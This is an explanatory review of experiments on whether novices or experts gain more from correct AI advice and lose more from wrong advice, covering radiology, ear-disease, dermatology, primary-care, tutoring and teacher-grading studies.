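In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants answered before and after seeing a real AI's answer. The AI had done well in the laboratory but did poorly on these images. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked Swedish doctors and medical students to look at photographs of eardrums and tell healthy ones from those with either of two kinds of middle-ear disease. One of the researchers made up the AI's answers.

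*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read children's medical notes and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In half the cases, software highlighted relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

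*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gave trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the only study outside medicine, asked professionally trained tutors and members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4 supplied the advice.

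| Study | Less trained | More trained | How often the advice was wrong | Performance without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students | 40 qualified radiographers | 9 of 21 examinations | Same people, answering first |
| Hedman and colleagues | 73 medical students | 34 doctors with at least 11 years' experience (plus 152 with less) | 3 of 21 images | Same people, answering first |
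| Kim and colleagues | 3 radiology residents | 3 neuroradiologists (plus 3 other radiologists) | False alarms in 10 of 20 scans | Same people and scans, weeks apart |
| Leroy and colleagues | 10 clinicians in training | 11 who had finished training | 10 of 42 decisions | Same people, different cases |
| Chen and colleagues | 48 members of the public | 47 tutors | 4 of 20 questions | Same people, different questions |
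| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 junior residents | 10 senior residents | Half of the cases | None |

Most of these error rates are higher than a good AI's would be. Hedman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an AI classified 96% of eardrum images correctly, while their own invented AI was right on 86%. Researchers need errors to study, but frequent errors may make people more wary. Students and radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in the AI at about 4 out of 5 at the start and between 3 and 3.5 at the end. Someone who has seen an AI be right hundreds of times might miss a rare mistake that these participants would have caught.

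Some researchers deliberately built up trust in the AI, which has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues made the AI right on the first five questions, and Kim and colleagues began by showing readers five scans that the software had marked correctly. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the losses measured in these experiments are at best a rough guide to the losses in everyday use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, likewise finds that the studies showing harm from relying on AI leave its size and duration uncertain.

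### Do novices gain more when the AI is right?

Three of the experiments report novices' and experts' accuracy with and without advice, split by whether the AI was right. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without advice, then with it.

| Study | AI right: less trained | AI right: more trained | AI wrong: less trained | AI wrong: more trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
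| Hedman and colleagues | 69% → 83% | 71% → 87% | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |
| Chen and colleagues | 77.7% → 86.6% | 74.9% → 79.4% | 46.4% → 24.5% | 48.4% → 34.0% |

(Chen and colleagues also tested advice with explanations. The figures here are for advice without them.)

In each of the two medical studies in the table, participants with less training probably gained about as much as those with more. Student radiographers improved by 13 points and qualified ones by 15, while medical students improved by 14 and the most experienced doctors by 16. The 2-point differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

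The size of these gains is less certain than the table suggests. Rainey and colleagues scored unaided answers on single images, but final answers on whole examinations, which contained two or more images. Participants had seen more of the evidence by the time they gave their final answers, so some of the improvement may not be due to the AI. Hedman and colleagues report that correct advice raised accuracy from 67% to 83% across all participants, but their tally of individual decisions implies a rise to only 78%. Their figures for wrong advice match the tally.

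Among the radiologists reading brain scans, novices gained far more than experts. In Kim and colleagues' study, the three inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. The three very experienced readers went from 94% to 97%. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the novices made 11 extra detections in total and the experts made one.

Two terms in the formula for net gain, the errors left to correct (1 − h) and the readiness to switch (s_R), explain why the studies differ. The neuroradiologists missed almost nothing, so the software had almost nothing to correct. On the images where the AI was right, the qualified radiographers were right only about half the time, so they had nearly as many mistakes to correct as the students. On the eardrum images where the AI was right, the medical students were already within two points of the most experienced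 doctors.

In the tutoring study, members of the public gained about 9 points from correct advice, while tutors gained 4.5. The public had been slightly more accurate without advice, so they had no more errors to correct than the tutors and must have gained more because they followed the advice more readily.

The autism study adds little on this point because the two groups differed by only two decisions. When the AI's suggestions were right, clinicians in training made the correct decision in 11 of 16 cases, and those who had finished training did so in 9 of 16.

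On this evidence, novices gain more than experts from right advice when they would otherwise make many more mistakes on the questions asked, which students don't always do. The luck that distorted comparisons among radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study doesn't explain these results, because the people compared here were grouped by training or experience, not by their scores on those questions.

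### Do novices lose more when the AI is wrong?

When the AI's advice was wrong, the less trained group was less accurate than the more trained group in every experiment that reports the two separately. But that isn't enough to show that wrong advice harms the less trained group more, because they may have been less accurate even without it.

The ear-infection study shows why unaided scores matter. On the three images where the AI was wrong, medical students scored 17% after seeing its advice and the most experienced doctors scored 36%. This 19-point gap is not evidence that experience protected the doctors from bad advice, because the students had been 21 points behind on the same images before they saw any. Wrong advice lowered the students' scores by 18 points and the experienced doctors' by 20. Hedman and colleagues write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced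 physicians, but their own figures show that they did.

Experience made some difference to how people responded to the AI. When it contradicted a right answer, students switched about 58% of the time and the most experienced doctors about 47% (s_W), which means they gave up 1.4 and 0.9 right answers for every one they kept. When the AI was right and they disagreed with it, students switched about 48% of the time and the doctors about 60%. The doctors were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy about as much as the students' because they had more right answers to lose. Only three images came with wrong advice, so a different choice of images could change the result.

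Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that novices lose more when the AI is wrong, because their novices and experts did equally well without it. In half of the scans, the software had marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. Without the software, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated these vessels as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings in each group. With it, the inexperienced radiologists did so in only 7, while the very experienced still did so in 19.

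The false alarms also led the novices to recommend more follow-up MRI scans. They recommended one for 21 of these findings with the software, up from 9 without it, whereas the very experienced readers went from 8 to 6. Each group had only three readers, so one unusual resident could account for much of the difference. The experiment focused on false alarms, so it provides little evidence on what happens when an AI misses a real aneurysm.

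In the tutoring study, the two groups also started at about the same level on questions where the AI would be wrong. Without advice, members of the public answered 46% of these correctly and tutors 48%. Wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 22 percentage points and the tutors' by 14. Chen and colleagues score over-reliance by the older method, which would classify more than half of the answers given without AI as over-reliance, so the change from the unaided score is the better measure.

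Other studies suggest the same pattern, but their evidence is weaker. In one, wrong advice lowered student radiographers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4. These scores are based on only 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers, so the drops amount to about five student answers and two radiographer answers. More convincingly, students said the AI had changed their mind in 33% of responses, compared with 19% for radiographers, though this counts changes in both directions.

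The autism study has the most dramatic figures but the least data. When the software suggested the wrong diagnosis, clinicians in training were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%). If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still come from trained clinicians about 7% of the time by chance. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, but that interaction also depends on the trained clinicians doing slightly worse than the trainees when the advice was right.

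In one case, the researchers accidentally left in the notes a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who saw the software's suggestion reached the right decision. But only three of the six who read the notes without it did, which suggests that many missed the sentence.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that junior residents' accuracy depended much more on whether the AI was right than senior residents' did. Junior residents chose the right next step for 77% of patients when the AI's risk estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong, while senior residents went from 91% to 89%. The juniors' accuracy fell further for cancers, from 92% to 48%, when the AI wrongly gave a low or middling risk. The seniors' accuracy on cancers rose slightly, probably by chance. The study had no condition without advice,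 so the juniors' fall combines the benefit of right estimates and the harm of wrong ones. The seniors' steady accuracy suggests that they would have made much the same decisions without the AI.

Novices seem more willing than experts to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Whether they also lose more accuracy depends on how many right answers they had. If they know nearly as much as the experts about the question, as in the aneurysm and tutoring studies, they lose more because they follow the AI more readily. If they know much less, they have fewer right answers to lose, and the two groups can lose equally, as they did with the eardrums. Experts can still lose a lot of accuracy, including in studies that had no novices for comparison.

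### How knowledge helps people catch errors

Knowledge can protect people from wrong advice in several ways, most simply by giving them an answer of their own. Someone who doesn't know what an inflamed eardrum looks like has no diagnosis to compare with the AI's, and someone who starts with a wrong answer gains nothing by sticking to it. Most of the experienced doctors' advantage on the three misleading images came from being right more often before the AI gave its answer. They kept enough of those right answers to stay ahead.

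Experts also tend to have a better sense of how far to trust their own answers. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, confident experts were usually right. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. When the AI disagreed, experts changed their diagnosis about 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they were not. The least experienced people tended to switch to the AI's diagnosis even when they were confident in their own.

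Knowledge also helps people recognise implausible advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. For right estimates, the median rating was 5 among senior residents and 4 among juniors. For wrong ones, it was 1 among seniors and 3 among juniors. The seniors could evidently tell that the wrong estimates didn't fit the descriptions. These estimates typically differed from the right ones by about 40 percentage points, and smaller errors would be harder to catch.

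People who notice that advice is doubtful don't always reach the right answer, however. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study lowered their quality ratings for wrong advice by about two and a half times as much as the other physicians did, yet they still misdiagnosed about half of the cases with wrong advice. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but when there are many possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject the AI's suggestion and still choose another wrong one, or suspect that it is wrong but have no better alternative.

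Knowing where to look and which tools to use helps a physician who doubts the advice reach a different diagnosis. Some of the X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss it. A physician who knows this can check those areas again, whatever the advice. In another case, overlapping ribs could look like a small lump, and the physician needed to magnify the image or adjust its contrast to find the real problems, which included a collapsed lung and a broken rib.

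The false alarms in Kim and colleagues' study provide a similar example. Half were loops in a blood vessel, and the rest were small branches or the widened starting points of branches, all harmless structures that can resemble an aneurysm. Readers could rotate the scan or view it from other angles to tell whether they were looking at an aneurysm, but this only helped if they knew what the harmless structures look like. The very experienced readers probably did, since the false alarms barely affected them. Checking didn't slow them down overall either, as they spent an average of 118 seconds on each scan with the software and 154 without it.

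Some tasks also make it hard for people to check the AI's advice. Doctors normally confirm fluid behind the eardrum by testing how well the eardrum moves, but Hedman and colleagues' participants couldn't do that. They had a still photograph, 30 seconds and the same one-line patient history for every image. This may be one reason why 11 years or more of experience protected doctors so little in that study. The senior residents in the breast-imaging study, by contrast, had a written description of every relevant finding, which they could compare with the AI's number. Experience may therefore protect people much better when they can examine the evidence than when they have only a quick look and the AI's answer.

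People can also resist wrong advice without knowing more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors followed wrong advice less than members of the public did, but they were no better at judging praise unaided (70% of questions right, compared with 71% for the public). Everyone had first completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so age or familiarity with AI could explain part of the difference. They also followed right advice less, which suggests that they trusted themselves more but were no better at telling when the AI was wrong.

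## Do experts turn down correct AI advice?

According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, people tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice, and highly trained experts do so most. Claims like this conflate thinking that AI advice is poor, changing one's answer less in response to it, and being less accurate as a result, though any of these can occur without the others.

The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy. By contrast, the self-described expert investors in Rahman and colleagues' study seemed to move less towards the AI's ranking without thinking less of its answers.

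Experts can also move less toward the advice without losing accuracy, since people who know more should usually give advice less weight. If the best weight is 0.2 for an expert and 0.8 for a novice, and they give the advice 0.2 and 0.6, only the novice has underused it. To show that experts turn down advice they should take, a study therefore has to compare what they did with what would have made them most accurate.

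### Forecasters who discounted all advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people, although psychologists had long assumed that people in general distrust algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth, and then revised their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate if the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 30% if they attributed it to other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on a statistical model's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred the model's estimate to their own.

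A later experiment compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, one about Tesla's car deliveries and two about world politics. As before, lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, which looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than a dislike of algorithms.

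When the advice came from people, professionals and lay people forecast about equally well, but when it came from an algorithm, the lay people did better. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate.

That conclusion is shaky because it rests on only three forecasts. The advice gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla fell short of that. It gave a 54% chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017, which happened. But it gave only a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The researchers scored forecasts by their squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 2. Copying the advice on all three questions would have given an average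 score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. With different questions, people who ignored the advice could easily have scored better than those who followed it.

The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but the experiment also didn't establish that they knew more about these particular questions. Like the baseball fans Arkes and colleagues studied, they may have had expertise that didn't help much with the task.

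### Doctors who responded to the AI label

To find out whether experts discount AI in particular, researchers need to compare it with an equally accurate source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, made this comparison with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six descriptions of invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the chance of infection. They then saw a positive or negative result and estimated the chance again. For some physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a quick urine test they already knew. For others, it came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result.

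The researchers gave the dipstick and the AI the same accuracy. Each would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection, and a negative one should cut them to a third. Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result.

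Huang and colleagues also estimated how much physicians responded to positive and negative results. The table applies those estimates to a physician who initially thinks an infection is 50% likely.

| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick result | After an AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. They gave too little weight to the AI's results, mainly the negative ones, even though these were the more informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool.

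The averages combine physicians who used the AI with those who ignored it. About 34% of those who saw AI results moved their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. The rest responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick, but they still underreacted to negative results.

The physicians who ignored the AI didn't seem to practise better medicine than the others, though they might be expected to if they had ignored it because they knew more. Huang and colleagues linked the physicians' clinics to national health records and found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how much they prescribed, whether they followed antibiotic guidelines or how many of their patients had avoidable hospital stays. Age and familiarity with generative AI made no difference either. Those who ignored the AI tended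 to work in clinics that used less technology, and were more likely to express scepticism about the tool or complain that they couldn't see how it worked.

Ignoring the AI result was a mistake for any physician who believed its stated accuracy. But some wrote that they didn't trust AI yet, and doubting that a new tool is as good as its makers say is a reason to give it less weight. The experiment shows that the AI label changed what physicians did, but not how much of the change was unreasonable. It also can't show how many diagnoses they got wrong, because the patients were invented. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. After positive results, there was no significant difference in prescribing.

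### Dermatologists who kept their wrong answers

An experiment with known answers gives a better idea of how much accuracy experts lose by rejecting advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, on a scale from 0 to 100. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

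Dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (s_R = 10%). They gave up their correct answer in 82 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (s_W = 14%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

The scoring makes these dermatologists look more stubborn than they were, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who rated a malignant lesion 20, saw the AI rate it 80 and moved to 55 had gone more than halfway to the right advice, but still counted as wrong. One who rated it 65 and moved to 58 after wrong advice counted as having switched from right to wrong. But the weight of advice, which counts partial moves, was also low, at about 0.1. These dermatologists were less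 accurate than the AI, so they had little reason to discount its advice so heavily.

More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI slightly less, but this didn't measurably reduce their gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among those with more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since neither group gained much, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference between them. It also had no lay participants, so it can't show whether dermatologists rejected more good advice than other people would have.

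Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) studied what physicians think when an AI contradicts them. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, they had physicians diagnose patients with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and drew on interviews, questionnaires and recordings of physicians thinking aloud. They argue that a contradiction should prompt physicians to examine both their own reasoning and the AI's advice. Physicians who did not do so often reached a wrong diagnosis, either because they relied on their beliefs instead of the patient's data or because they searched too superficially for further information.

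On this account, both rejecting and accepting advice can be ways to avoid a second look. That would help explain why the dermatologists were no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. But Jussupow and colleagues studied 68 novices and only 12 experienced physicians, so their work is more useful for understanding how physicians handle contradictions than for estimating how often experts reject good advice.

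### Radiologists who moved towards the AI but did not improve

Experts can also take advice and get no better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the chance of various abnormalities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether they saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and lab results. (Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists used data from this experiment.)

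Most of the radiologists read each patient only once, but 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same X-ray.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best possible combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

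When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, and only 16% of them said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. But on average they became no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains on some X-rays cancelled out losses on others. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure, with estimates roughly between 20% and 60%. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

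Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the losses. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but stops too early still ends up better off than one who doesn't move. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for a second error. They described each radiologist's final judgment with the equation

**log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)**

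The odds are the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it isn't, and taking their logarithm allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the AI evidence that adds to their own reading.

To work out what the AI added, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the correct answer from the AI's estimates and the radiologists' unaided ones. They then compared different accounts of how radiologists had used the AI. In the account that fit best by far, radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, as if the two were not based on the same X-ray. In that account, they also gave the AI's evidence much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own (d = 0.88).

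### Counting the same evidence twice

An invented example shows how these errors work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 160 patients with the disease and 160 without it. Half the patients with the shadow have the disease, so a radiologist who sees it should put the chance of disease at 50%. The AI then flags the X-ray as suspicious.

If the AI flags every X-ray with the shadow and no others, the flag adds nothing, and the chance of illness is still 50%. Suppose instead the AI uses other evidence and flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whether or not they have the shadow. Among patients with the shadow, it flags 128 who are ill and 32 who are healthy, so a flag raises the chance of illness to 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI's flag as independent of the shadow will say 80% in both cases, which is wrong in the first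 case because it counts the shadow twice.

With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would say about 59% in both cases. That is too high if the AI is only detecting the same shadow, and too low if it is using separate evidence. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the second case but do harm in the first.

Ignoring the overlap can lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks the disease is 70% likely and the AI's estimate is 35%. Since only 20% of patients have the disease, 35% by itself looks like evidence for it, and a radiologist who treats it as independent becomes more confident. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same X-ray, which may be a reason to become less confident. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although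 combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' unaided readings by what would happen if they treated the AI as independent. The table shows how much the AI actually changed their error. Error is the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the correct answer (0 or 1), and it averaged about 0.22.

| Treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
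|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, because a large gain on a quarter of the readings offsets smaller losses on the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these losses, it would usually be better to leave a case to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist than to a radiologist using the AI.

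This account depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not planned to use, and it assumes that radiologists' unaided estimates capture what they learned from the X-ray. The experiment measured the losses directly, without the model.

The Danish experiment tested for the same error without inferring what the physicians knew. In a second stage, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others that it hadn't. Physicians who knew about the overlap should have moved their estimates by about 7.3 points less. Instead, the two groups moved theirs by almost the same amount, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about three points. A reminder of the overlap appeared on every decision screen, so ignorance of it can't explain the result. In similar cases, physicians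 prescribed almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick result with a positive AI result as when they saw the AI result alone, although the dipstick added little or no new information.

### Do experts have information that the AI lacks?

The best defence of experts who override an AI is that they may have information the AI lacks. A doctor who has heard about a patient's persistent cough may have good reason to read an X-ray differently from an AI that has only the image. The override could then be correct given what the doctor knew, even if it looks wrong to an outside observer.

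The radiology experiment can test this because the researchers controlled who saw the clinical history, which the AI never used. Seeing the history reduced radiologists' error by 4.0%, so the extra information was useful. Radiologists' unaided judgments also helped to predict the right answer even when the AI's estimate was known. But radiologists still gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues judged this against the correct way to combine the two, which accounts for what each radiologist knew.

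Private information can't explain the main Danish result either. Researchers assigned physicians at random to the AI or the dipstick, so both groups had the same information about patients and the same medical knowledge on average. Fewer than 30% of physicians thought they could get more from a dipstick than the AI could. They might have seen the second stage differently, but leaving them out didn't change the results.

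The other experiments don't settle this question. The dermatologists saw only images, so they had no patient history to justify overruling the AI, but the experiment didn't vary what they knew. The national security professionals may have had inside knowledge of world events. If so, it didn't make them more accurate than lay people on the three forecasts tested, but three are too few to rule out that it would help on others.

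The case for doctors overruling AI may be stronger in ordinary practice than in the radiology experiment. All the patients in the experiment were being seen for the first time and had no earlier X-rays, so nobody could check whether a shadow had been there for years. A doctor who can make that comparison has more reason to overrule an AI that sees only the latest image. An AI that also read earlier scans and the patient's notes would share more of the doctor's evidence, so the doctor would have less reason to overrule it.

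## Why do experts sometimes miss the AI's errors?

Experts can't catch an error that is beyond their knowledge. But they also let through errors that they could have caught, sometimes with the evidence in front of them. They may never check the advice, or the advice may draw their attention away from the problem. The error may be in a case that experts also find hard. Or they may feel that the answer is the machine's responsibility and not theirs.

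These explanations are hard to tell apart because most experiments record only people's answers. A radiologist might report a clear X-ray because they never looked at the top of the lungs, or because they saw a shadow there and dismissed it.

### A wrong grade with the marking beside it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a grading error that was very easy to find. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject, already graded 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the answer's five parts were right. For some teachers, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, and asked what grade they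 would give.

The main measure was the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

**grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|**

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Error in the first grade | Fair grade | Average gap if a "colleague" gave the 5 | Average gap if an "AI" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
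| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the 5 was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label in a regression that adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, education and other factors. Without these adjustments, it was 0.20 points (14%) larger.

Suppose every teacher either left the harsh grade alone or corrected it fully. The raw averages would then mean that 46% left it alone when it was attributed to a colleague and 53% when it was attributed to an AI. So about half of the error remained in either case, and the AI label added a little more. Some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own grading habits, since no group graded the work without seeing a 5 first.

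When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers corrected less of the error than in the harsh case, whoever it came from. The estimate of the label's effect is imprecise, and by itself it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh grades than for lenient ones. They suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

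Experience didn't noticeably protect teachers, as the effect of the label didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was clear among teachers with postgraduate degrees, those under 51 and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. This is only weak evidence that the groups differ, because the uncertainty ranges of some estimates overlap. Teachers also didn't need to be keen on AI to leave its grade unchanged, as their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5.

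### Checks that never start

Teachers could find the error in the grading experiment by counting for a few seconds. But the grade had no consequences, and half of the teachers finished the whole survey in about seven minutes, so some may not have counted, though the experiment can't show how many.

The idea that people check less when a machine has already given an answer goes back to aviation research. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. The review also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

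*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an online fact-checking experiment, in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This can be sensible if confident answers are usually right, but it means confident errors get the least scrutiny. Less effort doesn't always lead to more mistakes, though. The very experienced radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study read brain scans faster with the software and still dismissed most of its false alarms.

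People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment. If they have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's, they may see no reason to check it.

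*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors in AI advice they were free to ignore. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, alongside their usual reference materials. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

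*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, compares physicians offered unaltered AI recommendations with physicians offered altered ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with the altered recommendations averaged 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases.

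These averages understate the effect of the errors because half of the cases in the second group came with unaltered advice. If the inserted errors affected only the cases that contained them, correct first choices fell by about 29 percentage points on those cases. But nobody worked without AI, so some of the fall may come from losing the help of good advice. All the physicians had also taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that they were still vulnerable after it.

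The results don't show whether these physicians failed to check the advice or checked it and found it convincing. Language models can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, which might make physicians less likely to catch the error when they check. Sánchez considers this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

People can miss an AI's errors even when they have all the knowledge they need and know that the AI makes mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), lay people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, a task on which they normally made few errors. A biased AI led them to misclassify one kind of pattern. In a later experiment with a biased AI, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 82% of participants who received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors. On average, those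 who noticed errors thought about a fifth of the AI's recommendations were wrong. But participants who accepted more of its bad advice also tended to find it more helpful, so a general awareness of errors evidently didn't help everyone spot them.

### Attention that follows the marks

Advice can also affect where people look. Before today's AI, many radiologists used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms to draw attention to cancers they might overlook. But the software missed some cancers too, and radiologists might pay less attention to the areas it left unmarked.

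For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 mammogram cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had failed to mark 20 of them. Twenty professional readers saw the software's marks and another 19 did not. Both groups decided which women to recall for further tests.

| Where the software placed its marks | Cancers | Recalled by readers without the marks | Recalled by readers with the marks |
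|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Nowhere | 9 | 46% | 21% |

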